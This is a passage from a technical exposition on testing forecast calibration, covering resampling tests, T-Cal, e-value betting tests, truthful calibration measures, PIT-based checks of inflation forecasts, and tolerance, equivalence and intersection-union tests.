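*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates the size of this error for a version of the measure that squares the gaps. If a calibrated forecaster's n forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tester divides that range into K equal parts, the average squared gap is about K/(6n). With K = 10 and n = 100, this is 0.017, or a typical gap of 13 percentage points. A gap of that size is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

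Simulation can show how large a calibration error a calibrated forecaster would get by chance. In consistency resampling, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues used in 2019 to test classifiers, the tester draws a new set of forecasts from the original ones and simulates an outcome for each. A simpler version keeps the original forecasts and simulates only the outcomes, so that an event with a forecast of 30% happens in about 30% of the simulations. In either version, the tester calculates the calibration error of the simulated record and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulations with a larger error than the real record.

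Silva Filho and colleagues apply the simpler version to a toy classifier that assigns probabilities to three classes. Its calibration error was 0.179, and only about 1.6% of the simulated errors were larger, so the test rejects calibration. A version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test for several classes gave a p-value of 0.0003 on the same data, but the researchers warn against using it on such small samples. The simulation doesn't need the chi-squared approximation, but it draws outcomes independently, so it would give too many false alarms for the town with ten-day spells of weather.

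A model with a lower calibration error can fail such a test while one with a higher error passes. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers before and after various corrections to their probabilities. One corrected version of a network passed with a calibration error of 1.84%, while another version of the same network failed with an error of 1.57%. This may be partly because the second version could output only a limited set of probabilities, so the researchers used binomial tests on it instead of their main method.

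### A limit on every test of calibration

Lee and colleagues proved that without some assumption about how the true frequency varies with the forecast, no test can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite sample. Better grouping and more data therefore cannot solve the problem completely.

To see why, imagine a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the true frequency of events on the vertical axis. For a calibrated forecaster, the curve is the diagonal. Suppose instead that the true curve swings between ten points above the diagonal and ten points below it a billion times as the forecast rises from 20% to 80%. The forecaster is badly miscalibrated, since most forecasts are wrong by several points or more.

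A tester with 1,000 different forecasts in that range will almost never have two from the same swing of the curve. He doesn't know where the swings are, so as far as he knows, each event's true frequency is as likely to be above its forecast as below it by the same amount. On average the frequency equals the forecast, and the outcomes look just like those of a calibrated forecaster. With a trillion forecasts he could detect this curve, but he could still miss one that swings faster.

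The formal result assumes that forecasts can take any value in a range and that the true curve, which gives the event's actual probability at each forecast value, is continuous but otherwise unrestricted. For any test with a 5% significance level and any sample size, there are curves with an average error of ten percentage points that the test detects no more than about 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting one forecaster in twenty at random. The result does not apply to a weather service that announces only multiples of 10%, because each number then recurs often enough for a binomial test.

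Detection becomes possible if the curve is smooth. Lee and colleagues describe smoothness with a number s. For s = 1, the gap between frequency and forecast can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the forecast. With n forecasts over K classes, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1)).

For yes-or-no events (K = 2) and s = 1, the exponent is −2/5, so detecting an error half as large takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with about 90 times as much for a classifier with ten classes. A tester who knew the form of the error in advance, for example that all forecasts are too low by the same amount, would need four times as much.

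The T-Cal test achieves the best possible rate up to a small factor. It groups the forecasts at several different widths, corrects each measured error for chance, and rejects if the error is too large at any width. It rejected all nine neural networks examined in their original, uncorrected form. Its false-alarm rate is correct even if the curve isn't smooth, but its power is then not guaranteed.

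### Tests that need no groups

Some recent tests don't require the tester to choose groups. The simplest uses the running total of errors from the previous section, found by sorting the forecasts and adding up y − p. Sadatsafavi and Petkau split this total into two parts. The first is its final value, which shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. The second is the largest distance between the running total and a straight line from zero to that final value. If the forecaster is calibrated, the two parts are independent in large samples, so the tester can combine their p-values.

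This helps detect the overconfident forecaster who gave 100 events a 20% chance and another 100 an 80% chance, when 30 and 70 happened. Her running total ends at zero, and its peak of 1.8 standard deviations was too low for the original test to reject her forecasts. But a path that has to end at zero usually stays closer to it, so the same peak is less likely to occur by chance. The combined p-value is about 0.025, which is low enough to reject them. In simulations, Sadatsafavi and Petkau's version was more powerful than the original in almost all cases. The exceptions included forecasts with the right spread but the wrong overall level.

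The test that Chatterjee and Barber proposed in September 2026 compares neighbours. The tester sorts the forecasts, multiplies each error y − p by the error of the next forecast in line, and averages the products. If the forecaster is calibrated, the errors are as likely to pull in opposite directions as in the same one, in the sense that each product has an expected value of zero. If forecasts near 10% come with a true frequency of 20%, both errors in a pair average 0.1, and their product averages 0.01. The tester rejects if

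√n × (average product) / √(average of p²(1 − p)²)

exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% cut-off of the normal distribution.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that this test will eventually detect any given miscalibration. This is consistent with the limit in T-Cal, because the sample size the test needs to work well depends on the curve, and no single size is enough for all curves. In one of their examples, the true curve jumps between 20 points above the diagonal and 20 points below it, 25 times over the range of forecasts. The average squared error is 0.04. Sorting the forecasts into ten groups can reveal at most 0.016 of it, because most of the errors cancel within each group. With 10,000 forecasts, the average product has an expected value of at least 0.0379.

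This flexibility makes the test less powerful when the error is simple. If the forecasts are all close to 10% and the true frequency is 20%, the plain one-sided Z test has about a 50% chance of rejecting after 25 events. The test based on neighbours needs roughly 220 events to reach the same chance.

Henzi and colleagues replace the groups of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with a bet. As in the betting test of exactness, a skeptic bets on a rival probability for each event, but here he estimates that probability from earlier forecasts and outcomes, assuming only that the true frequency of events never falls as the forecast rises.

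When forecasts are dated, the skeptic bets in chronological order. Patients in a medical study have no natural order, so a tester could try different orders until one happened to make the skeptic rich. Averaging his final wealth over all possible orders removes this choice, and the result is still a valid e-value because an average of e-values is an e-value. This average is impossible to compute in practice, since even 20 patients can be arranged in more than two billion billion ways. Henzi and colleagues therefore prove their main results for the test that uses the full average, and apply a feasible version to data.

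The e-value test controls its false-alarm rate at every sample size, and its result does not depend on how researchers group the forecasts. Researchers can also add evidence from a later independent study by multiplying the e-values. Given enough data, the ideal version of the test can detect essentially all forms of miscalibration. In the Taiwan example, where the Hosmer-Lemeshow p-values varied widely, the new test gave clear evidence against the original model.

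The main disadvantage is lower power. In simulations, the feasible version rejected miscalibrated forecasts less often than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Henzi and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because analysts often run the older test on such large data sets that it rejects even acceptable models. That argument is much weaker for someone with a few hundred forecasts, who is more likely to miss a serious error than to detect a trivial one.

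### Why an exact forecaster can look worse calibrated

Calibration measures can also mislead people who use them to compare forecasters. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An exact forecaster states each one, so she never uses the same number twice. If the tester calculates the expected calibration error without grouping forecasts, each forecast is its own category, with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. Each of her forecasts then counts as wrong by at least 1/3, and her average error is about 0.48.

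A forecaster who ignores all the information and always says 50% does far better, with an average error of about 0.013 after 1,000 events. Even one who always says 51%, and so is not calibrated, has an average error of only about 0.015.

Grouping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues show that for every calibration measure known before theirs, a forecaster who replaces every forecast with her own average never gets a worse result, whatever the outcomes. A doctor whose employer judged her by such a measure would have a reason to give every patient the same risk estimate. The simulation test that keeps the forecasts fixed doesn't put the exact forecaster at this disadvantage, because outcomes simulated from her forecasts also produce errors of about 0.48. The problem arises when people treat a lower measured error as proof of better calibration.

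One test of calibration divides the forecasts into two groups at a cut-off q, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In each group, the tester adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the sum. The tester then adds the two squares, divides by T², the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all values of q.

This measure is truthful, meaning that stating the true probabilities minimises its expected value. Suppose a forecaster states r when the true probability is p, and the outcomes are independent. For any fixed group, the expected squared sum is

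(Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's own error, which is zero if she tells the truth, and the second is luck. The total luck across both groups is the same wherever the cut-off falls, so the forecaster can't reduce it by moving events from one group to the other. The usual grouped measures divide each squared sum by the size of its group, so luck counts for less when the events are in one large group. This rewards a forecaster for giving every event the same probability.

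In the example, the expected result is about 0.241/T for the exact forecaster and 0.250/T for the constant 50% forecaster. The difference is small, as it should be, because both forecasters are calibrated and the test measures calibration. The guarantee covers forecasts for a batch of independent events. For forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, Hartline and colleagues cite earlier measures that are only approximately truthful.

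### Forecasts of quantities

Central banks and weather services often forecast a quantity, such as next month's inflation or tomorrow's temperature, by giving a probability distribution over its possible values. Statisticians test these forecasts using the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a forecaster's distribution for inflation is a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and inflation turns out to be 3.64%, the PIT is 0.95.

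If the forecasts are exact, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Forecasts with this property are called probabilistically calibrated. A tester can check whether a histogram of the PITs is flat, or use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between the observed distribution of the PITs and a uniform one.

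The shape of the histogram also suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. If the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the extremes and the histogram is U-shaped. For example, if a forecaster halves the true standard deviation of a bell curve, 41% of outcomes will fall outside her 90% intervals. If the distributions are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle, and if they are consistently too high or too low, it slopes.

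Forecasts can produce a flat PIT histogram without being exact. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a forecaster who knows the correct bell curve but tosses a coin before each forecast. Depending on the result, she moves half of the probability to a copy of the curve one unit higher or lower. All her forecasts are wrong, but the errors in the two directions cancel and the PITs are uniform.

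A stricter test can sometimes detect miscalibration that doesn't show in the histogram. In *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) require that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Their test compares the real pairs of forecasts and outcomes with pairs whose outcomes are drawn from the forecasts. In one example, they fitted a straight-line model to 100 data points and checked it on 50 more. The outcomes fell below the model's stated quantiles about as often as they should, but the stricter test rejected calibration at the 5% level.

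Weather forecasters often run a model 20 to 50 times with slightly different starting conditions instead of stating a full distribution. The tester then records the rank of the actual outcome among the runs. If the runs represent the uncertainty correctly, every rank is equally likely.

Arnold and colleagues turned both checks into betting tests that the tester can monitor as results arrive, and applied them to weather forecasts. The skeptic fits a flexible curve, such as a beta distribution, to the earlier PITs. His wealth is then multiplied by the curve's height at the next PIT. If the earlier PITs clustered near 0 and 1, the curve is high there, and he profits if the clustering continues.

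### Monitoring inflation forecasts

In August 2026, Grob and colleagues published a large application of these tests. They built nine models to forecast annual inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Some models were simple, such as a bell curve around the latest inflation rate. Other models used about 20 economic data series. Among them were Bayesian vector autoregressions, which model how several series move together. Each model first learned from 40% of the data and then issued a new forecast every month, using only the data up to that month. This produced 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area.

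The researchers compared the betting test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test applied to the whole period. For the one-month forecasts, they treated an e-value of 100 as a clear rejection. The Bayesian models were overconfident. In the United States, their e-values rose sharply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, reaching between 10^15 and 10^36 in the cases reported, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject their one-month forecasts. Testing all 108 combinations of nine models, four horizons and three regions might produce about one false alarm at the 1% level, but chance cannot explain e-values this large.

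The results for another model, which summarises the data series in a few common factors, show why timing matters. Its one-month forecasts for the euro area had a Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value of 0.815. The skeptic's wealth stayed near its starting value for most of the period, but from late 2022 it climbed to about 10^7, as inflation moved far more than the model had allowed for. In the United States, the same model's distributions were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The histogram for the whole period looked flat, with a p-value of 0.97, though the e-value had reached about 10^4 in the 1990s.

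The betting test also missed some miscalibration. When the American forecasts changed from too wide to too narrow, the skeptic was still betting on the old error and lost money. For one machine-learning model in the euro area, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected the one-month forecasts with a p-value of 0.004, while the skeptic's wealth was below its starting value most of the time. Grob and colleagues conclude that the simpler models were often the best calibrated, but their results also show notable miscalibration in those models' one-month forecasts for the United States, mostly in the 1990s.

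Forecasts for several months ahead overlap, so a single shock can affect many of them. Testing them therefore requires the separate games (twelve for twelve-month forecasts) and the higher threshold described in the previous section. At the 1% level, the highest wealth reached in each game, averaged across the games, has to reach about 299 for three-month forecasts, 487 for six-month and 675 for twelve-month, instead of 100.

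Besides raising the threshold, splitting the record leaves far fewer bets in each game, and the skeptic has to learn the shape of the error separately in each. If a typical bet multiplies his wealth by 1.05, he would turn $1 into about $9 billion over 470 bets in a single game, but into less than $7 over the 39 bets in each of twelve games. In the euro area, each of the twelve games has at most 15 forecasts.

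The results show this loss of power. In the euro area, the betting test gave strong evidence that the rolling average of past inflation was miscalibrated at one month, but not at longer horizons. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did reject calibration at twelve months, with a p-value of 0.01, but that p-value is hard to trust because the standard version of the test assumes independent PITs. At longer horizons, the betting test detected only very large errors. During the inflation surge after the pandemic, the e-values of the Bayesian models rose sharply at every horizon, including twelve months.

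## What rejecting exactness or calibration establishes

When a test rejects a forecaster's probabilities, the result looks like a refutation of the probabilities alone. In fact it contradicts a combination of four claims:

1. The stated probabilities are exact or, in a test of calibration, the forecaster is calibrated.
2. The record shows correctly whether each event happened.
3. The events depend on one another only in ways that the test allows for.
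4. The tester chose the test, and the forecasts to apply it to, before seeing the outcomes.

If all four claims are true, a test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time. A rejection therefore means that at least one claim is false or something improbable has happened. The test can't show which, so anyone who blames the forecaster needs separate reasons to trust the record, the assumption about dependence and the choice of test.

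### Other causes of a rejection

Errors in the record distort a test most when events are rare. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 machines a 1% chance of failing this year. If the record-keeper wrongly lists 1% of the working machines as failed, the expected number of recorded failures rises from 10 to almost 20. This excess is about three standard deviations, so a test will usually reject her exact forecasts, even though 99% of the entries are correct. The forecaster and the record-keeper may also define the event differently, for instance if she forecasts rain anywhere in town and he counts only rain at the airport.

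A record of true outcomes can still mislead a tester if some outcomes become known sooner than others. Suppose an engineer correctly gives each of 100 pumps a 4% chance of failing this year. A failure is known as soon as it happens, but nobody can confirm that a pump survived the year until the year ends. After six months, the only forecasts with known outcomes might be those for two pumps that failed. A tester who treated these two as an ordinary sample would get a p-value of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

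Dependence between events can also cause rejections, as it did for the exact forecaster who answered ten batches of ten related questions and failed the binomial test 61% of the time. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) tests a simulated robot that estimates its own position. Estimates made moments apart share most of their information, so Valentin uses a betting test with a stronger null hypothesis, that each estimate is right on average given everything that happened before it. A rejection may then simply mean that the robot did not correct for a pattern in its past errors.

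The result also depends on the choice of test, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can give different results for different groupings. *A comparison of goodness-of-fit tests for the logistic regression model* (Hosmer and colleagues, 1997) reports p-values from 0.020 to 0.159 for the same fitted model, using six software packages that form the groups differently. A researcher who tried all six and reported the lowest p-value would have a false-alarm rate above 5%.

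Choosing among forecasters has the same effect. If a tester applies a 5% test to 100 exact forecasters, he will reject about five on average. If their records are independent, the chance that he rejects at least one is 99.4%. Rejecting the forecaster with the worst record at the 5% level is therefore very little evidence against her. The tester could instead reject a forecaster only if the p-value is below 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which keeps the chance of rejecting any exact forecaster at or below 5%. He could also retest the forecaster with the worst record, using only new forecasts.

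The problem also arises when a tester checks a single forecaster in several ways. Valentin calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false rejection.

### Conclusions people draw from a rejection

If the record is accurate, the test was suitable and chance is an unlikely explanation, it is reasonable to conclude that some of the stated probabilities were wrong, though people often want to conclude more.

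A test can reject exactness even when the forecaster's error is small, if the record is long enough. If a forecaster says 10% and the true probability is 10.5%, the event happens on average 10.5 times in 100 forecasts instead of 10, and the standard deviation is about 3. The two-sided binomial test rejects 4.8% of such records, compared with 4.4% if the forecasts are exact, so it can hardly detect the error. Over 50,000 forecasts, the expected surplus is 250 events, or about 3.7 standard deviations, and the test rejects about 96% of the time.

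The tester can estimate the size of the error with a confidence interval, which is the range of probabilities that a test on the same data would not reject. Suppose the forecast is 10%. With 5,250 events in 50,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.2% to 10.8%, and the p-value is about 0.0002. With 17 events in 100, the interval runs from about 10% to 26%, and the p-value is about 0.04. The long record gives much stronger evidence that the forecast is wrong, although the error there is at most about 0.8 percentage points, while in the short record it could be as large as 16.

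*Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007) shows how sample size affects the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, using simulated intensive care patients. When actual mortality differed from predicted mortality by only 0.4%, the test rejected the model in 10% of simulations with 5,000 patients, 34% with 10,000 and 100% with 50,000. When the predictions were perfect, the number of patients did not affect how often the test rejected the model.

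A rejected forecast can still be useful. For example, someone may find an umbrella worth carrying only when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. After a forecast of 10%, they will leave it at home, which is the right decision even if the true chance is 15%. To call a forecast useless, we would need to know which decisions people base on it and what they would use instead.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau fitted a model to only 500 heart attack patients and used it to predict the risk of death within 30 days for 23,034 others. Their test rejected calibration with a p-value below 0.001. On average, the model overestimated the risk by 8.6 percentage points for patients with a predicted risk above 23%, but underestimated it by only 0.4 points for everyone else. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 81.0% of the time, compared with 81.4% for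 a model that was fitted to 17,796 patients and passed the test. A hospital could therefore use the rejected model to decide which patients to see first, but should be careful about using it to tell a high-risk patient her chance of dying.

Rejecting one forecast also doesn't show that a rival forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster says 10% every day, another says 30%, and it rains on 17 days out of 100. The binomial test rejects both forecasts, since 17 is 2.3 standard deviations above the 10 wet days expected under the first and 2.8 below the 30 expected under the second. The data are about nine times as probable under 10% as under 30%. To support the rival, a tester would have to compare the two forecasts directly, and even strong evidence favoring the rival's forecast over the other would not show that it is exact.

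Rejecting exactness means that at least one stated probability in the record was wrong. It doesn't imply that the next forecast will be wrong. The true chance of rain could have been 10% on half of the days and 24% on the rest, which is consistent with 17 wet days, and half of the forecasts would then have been exact.

Errors can also be temporary. Valentin tested a model that predicted each day's maximum temperature at a weather station in 2016, using a skeptic who bet that fewer than 90% of outcomes would fall inside the model's 90% intervals. The skeptic's wealth passed the $20 threshold between about day 100 and day 150, after a run of misses, then fell back as later intervals contained the outcome more often. The alarm was still evidence that the model had been overconfident, but it would be a poor guide to that autumn's forecasts. To predict further errors, the tester would need a reason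 to think the cause persists, such as similar errors in the latest forecasts.

A forecast rejected at the 5% level can have much more than a 5% chance of being exact. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each give 100 events a probability of 10%. For 900 of them this is exact, and for the other 100 the true probability is 15%. The two-sided binomial test rejects about 40 of the exact forecasters (4.4%) and about 33 of the others (33%), so a rejected forecaster has about a 55% chance of being exact. This chance depends on how common exact forecasters are and how wrong the others tend to be, and the p-value includes neither.

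### The objection that no forecast is exactly right

Lai and colleagues object to tests of exactness because a long record usually leads to rejection, which reveals little about how good the forecasts are. Lane makes a similar point about tests of calibration, noting that real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly.

Valentin calculates how the evidence grows when a forecaster's outcomes vary slightly more than her bell curves imply. If the standard deviation is larger by a fraction ε, the usual test statistic is about ε√(2n) after n forecasts. With an error of 0.1%, which hardly anyone would care about, the statistic reaches the cut-off of 1.96 after about 1.9 million forecasts.

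The objection has less force when exact calibration is plausible. According to Sadatsafavi and Petkau, it can be plausible when researchers test a model on another random sample from the population they developed it on, or when they have just recalibrated it. Rejecting calibration is then informative because people had reason to believe the model was calibrated.

Researchers can also use the objection to excuse a rejection. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* describes a model that predicts kidney injury in patients with sepsis. In the validation group, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test gave a p-value of 0.0024. The researchers still judged the model adequately calibrated, citing the test's sensitivity to sample size and a calibration curve that looked acceptable. They may be right, but the test's sensitivity doesn't establish that the error was small.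 The intensive care simulations suggest that a trivial error seldom leads to a rejection unless the sample is very large.

A better response is to state, before looking at the data, how large an error would matter. The test is then designed to accept miscalibration up to that size, called the tolerance. *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples* (Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow, 2020) modifies the Hosmer-Lemeshow test because, in large samples, errors too small to matter in practice often lead to rejection.

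### Tolerance nulls and equivalence tests

Suppose the tester of a 10% forecast will tolerate an error of up to one percentage point. His null hypothesis is then that the true probability lies between 9% and 11%. He rejects it only if the number of events would be improbably high even for 11%, or improbably low even for 9%. With 50,000 events, the upper cut-off is about 5,637, so a record with 5,250 no longer leads to a rejection. If he rejects the hypothesis, he can conclude that the error is larger than one point.

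Valentin proposes such tolerances for safety-critical systems, whose developers need a test with a clear pass or fail result. The tolerance is typically 1 to 5 percentage points. For the temperature model, Valentin checked 18 kinds of prediction interval, from narrow to wide, and compared the share of outcomes inside each with the stated share. Over 365 days, the test rejected the model with zero tolerance but passed it with a tolerance of 2 points.

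Valentin calls one version of this rule a "one-sided equivalence test", although its null hypothesis is that the forecasts are close enough, and failing to reject that hypothesis does not demonstrate it. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the error is larger than the tolerance, and the forecaster passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis. This is usually done with two one-sided tests. To show that a set of 90% intervals contains between 88% and 92% of outcomes in the long run, the tester must reject both the hypothesis that the true share is 88% or less and the hypothesis that it is 92% or more.

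The table shows which observed shares would pass each kind of test. It covers only the 90% intervals and uses a tolerance of 2 points, a significance level of 5% and cut-offs from the normal approximation.

| Null hypothesis about the true share | Passes with 365 forecasts | Passes with 3,650 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 90% | 86.9% to 93.1% | 89.0% to 91.0% |
| Between 88% and 92% (tolerance null) | 84.7% to 94.8% | 86.9% to 92.9% |
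| 88% or less, or 92% or more (equivalence test) | No result passes | 88.9% to 91.3% |

After a year of daily forecasts, a model whose 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes would pass the test with a tolerance null. A model whose intervals contained exactly 90% would fail the equivalence test, because a year is too short to rule out a true share of 88%. No model can pass the equivalence test with fewer than about 600 forecasts. A model whose true share is 90% needs about 1,900 forecasts, or more than five years of daily forecasts, to have an 80% chance of passing.

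More data makes the tolerance test harder to pass and the equivalence test easier. Valentin's one-sided rule, which checks intervals of every width at once and tests only for overconfidence, passes a model if the observed shares are never more than 14.2 points too low after 100 forecasts, or 8.4 points after 365. A developer who wanted a pass would therefore have a reason to submit less data. The choice of which hypothesis to presume depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

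Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, chose an equivalence test for experts because they considered it worse to certify a badly calibrated expert than to reject a good one. Their null hypothesis is that the expert is not well calibrated, and they allow a margin of 5 percentage points on either side of the stated confidence. The common alternative is to compare the share of correct intervals directly with the stated share. If the two must match exactly, a good expert becomes less likely to pass as the number of intervals grows. An expert whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated has a 30% chance of getting exactly 8 out of 10 right, but only a 14% chance of getting exactly 40 out of 50.

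The equivalence test avoids this problem but needs far more questions than experts usually answer. Most applications have fewer than 20, and 58 experts on the future of the Great Barrier Reef answered 13. With two one-sided tests, an expert must answer about 170 questions before any result could show that their 80% intervals contain the true value between 75% and 85% of the time. Dharmarathne and colleagues conclude that formal tests of experts' calibration may be prohibitively expensive.

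*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) studies tolerant calibration testing, which uses two thresholds. The tester must answer "yes" if the miscalibration is below the lower threshold and "no" if it is above the higher one. Either answer is acceptable in between. Each required answer must have at least a 2/3 probability of being correct, which the tester can raise by repeating the test on new data and taking the majority answer. A "yes" is then evidence of approximate calibration, because a forecaster above the higher threshold would be unlikely to get one. The gap between the thresholds must be at least proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving the minimum gap takes four times as much data.

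Hu and colleagues measure miscalibration by roughly how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. This avoids the limit that Lee and colleagues proved. The forecaster whose true frequencies swing rapidly around the diagonal could become almost calibrated by replacing the forecasts within each full swing with their average. No forecast would move by more than the width of the swing, so her error under this measure is tiny and the tester doesn't need to detect it.

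### Testing for a different kind of error

The null hypothesis also determines which errors a test can detect. Valentin tested the year of temperature forecasts in two other ways. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for any kind of miscalibration rejected the model with a p-value of 0.001, because its predictions were slightly biased in one direction. A one-sided test for overconfidence passed the model, even with no tolerance. Valentin argues that a forecasting scientist could fairly send the model back for retraining because of the first result, and that a safety engineer could fairly cite the second as evidence that the model is fit for use.

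The engineer's argument has two weaknesses. A pass after 365 forecasts is limited evidence, for the reasons given above. The one-sided test also misses only small biases, though Valentin describes it as effectively blind to bias. A bias of a fifth of a standard deviation lowers the coverage of a model's 90% intervals only to 89%, but a bias of a full standard deviation lowers it to 74%, and the test would soon flag the model as overconfident.

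Some monitors check only whether a forecaster's calibration has changed. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes one for models in everyday use. Its null hypothesis requires only that the probability integral transforms (PITs) of the outcomes are independent and keep the same distribution over time, whereas the null hypothesis in a test of calibration requires them to be uniform.

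The monitor ranks each new PIT among all those so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A skeptic bets that the ranks will cluster, and the monitor raises an alarm if the bets make enough money. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

The forecaster who always halves the true standard deviation will probably never set off this alarm, because her PITs always cluster near 0 and 1 and their distribution is therefore stable. A test of calibration would soon reject her forecasts. If she corrected her standard deviations, the monitor might well raise an alarm even though her forecasts had improved. An alarm is evidence of change, for better or worse, and the absence of an alarm does not rule out serious miscalibration. A stable error is at least easier to handle, because users who know about it can adjust the forecasts themselves.

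The lack of an alarm is not even strong evidence against a late change. Farran spreads the skeptic's stake over all possible starting times and puts less money on later ones. To set off the alarm alone, a bet that starts at the 100th forecast must multiply its stake by about 200,000, compared with 40 for a bet that starts at the first. Evidence of a change also weakens over time, because the monitor compares new PITs with a group that gradually fills with PITs from after the change.

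### What it means when a test does not reject

A failure to reject does not prove calibration, because a test with low power seldom rejects even when the forecasts are poorly calibrated. Researchers sometimes treat a failure to reject as proof anyway. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate in patients*, a study of people with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, describes a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value above 0.05 as acceptance of the hypothesis that calibration is good.

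How much a pass should raise our confidence in a forecast depends on how often a wrong forecast would also pass. Suppose the forecast is 10%, and we think the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 15%. With 100 events, the two-sided binomial test passes about 96% of exact forecasts and 67% of wrong ones, so a pass raises the probability that the forecast is exact from 50% to only about 59%. With 500 events, the test rejects the wrong forecast about 90% of the time, and a pass raises the probability to about 91%. If the alternative is 10.5% instead of 15%, a pass after 100 events barely changes the probability from 50%.

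A confidence interval shows this weakness. If 10 of 100 events happen, the observed frequency matches a forecast of 10% exactly, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 5% to 18%.

Valentin's robot simulations show that a test can easily miss a known fault. The robot's software assumed that the robot was not drifting, but it drifted in every simulation. At the standard rate of drift, the test raised no alarm in 17 of 20 runs of up to 500 steps. When the drift was twice as fast, it raised no alarm in 11 of 20.

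## Testing whether at least one of several forecasts is correct

People who need a probability often have several to choose from. Suppose three engineers read the same maintenance records and estimate the chance that a certain kind of valve sticks within a year. Their estimates are 2%, 5% and 10%. The owner of the valves may want to know whether any of these estimates could be right.

The at-least-one null is the hypothesis that at least one forecast in a named set is exact, so rejecting it shows that none of them is exact. It is easy to confuse with the all-exact null, the hypothesis that every forecast in the set is exact. Rejecting the all-exact null shows only that at least one forecast is not exact, and the others may still be exact.

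For the three engineers, the all-exact null is false regardless of the data, because the same event can't have a probability of 2%, 5% and 10% given the same information. The all-exact null is worth testing when the forecasts concern different events. If one engineer estimates 2% for valves, 5% for pumps and 10% for motors, her manager can ask whether all of her estimates are right, or whether at least one is.

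### How to combine the tests

To test the at-least-one null at the 5% level, the tester tests each forecast at the full 5% level and rejects the null only if every one of these tests rejects. He doesn't need a stricter level to allow for the number of forecasts. The proof takes two lines:

- Suppose one member of the set is exact. Its own test then rejects with a probability of at most 5%.
- The combined test rejects only if every member's test rejects, including that one, so its probability of rejecting is also at most 5%.

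Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union ("this forecast is exact, or that one is"), and it is rejected only by results that reject every forecast, which form the intersection of the individual tests' rejection regions. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters here because all three engineers' forecasts are tested on the same valves.

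Regulators use the same argument for generic drugs, as Berger and Hsu explain in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*. Most generics need proof that they are equivalent to the brand-name version. The null hypothesis is that the two versions differ by at least 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly 25% upwards or 20% downwards. As in the equivalence tests of the previous section, the generic passes if two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, rule out a difference that large in either direction.

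Several hypotheses in a union can sometimes be true together, although a drug can't be both too strong and too weak. The philosopher Deborah Mayo raised this case in the discussion of *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014). She imagined a job candidate who must show ability in both philosophy and statistics, and concluded that the 5% guarantee still holds if the candidate is weak in both. The employer would have to make two mistakes to hire this candidate wrongly, and making both can't be more likely than making one of them.

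By contrast, a tester rejects the null hypothesis that all the forecasts are exact if any one of them fails its test. He therefore has to divide the significance level by the number of forecasts, as he does when testing many forecasters at once. With three forecasts and an overall level of 5%, he runs each test at about 1.7%.

The correction can change the result. Suppose the engineer with three estimates sees 9 of 200 valves stick, when she expected 4, while her forecasts for pumps and motors match the results exactly. If her 2% forecast for valves is exact, the chance of 9 or more sticking is 2.0%. A two-sided test of that forecast alone would reject it, because 2.0% is below the 2.5% allowed in each direction. The corrected test allows only 0.83% in each direction, so it would need at least 10 stuck valves to reject the all-exact null.

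The two nulls also need different e-values, the betting measure of evidence introduced earlier. For the at-least-one null, the e-value is the smallest of the members' e-values. If one member is exact, the smallest can't exceed that member's e-value, whose expected value is at most 1. For the all-exact null, the tester can use the average of the members' e-values, which Henzi and Ziegel (2022) note in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* is also an e-value. With three members, if two e-values are close to zero, the third has to reach about 60 for the average to reach 20.

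### Three forecasts, two records

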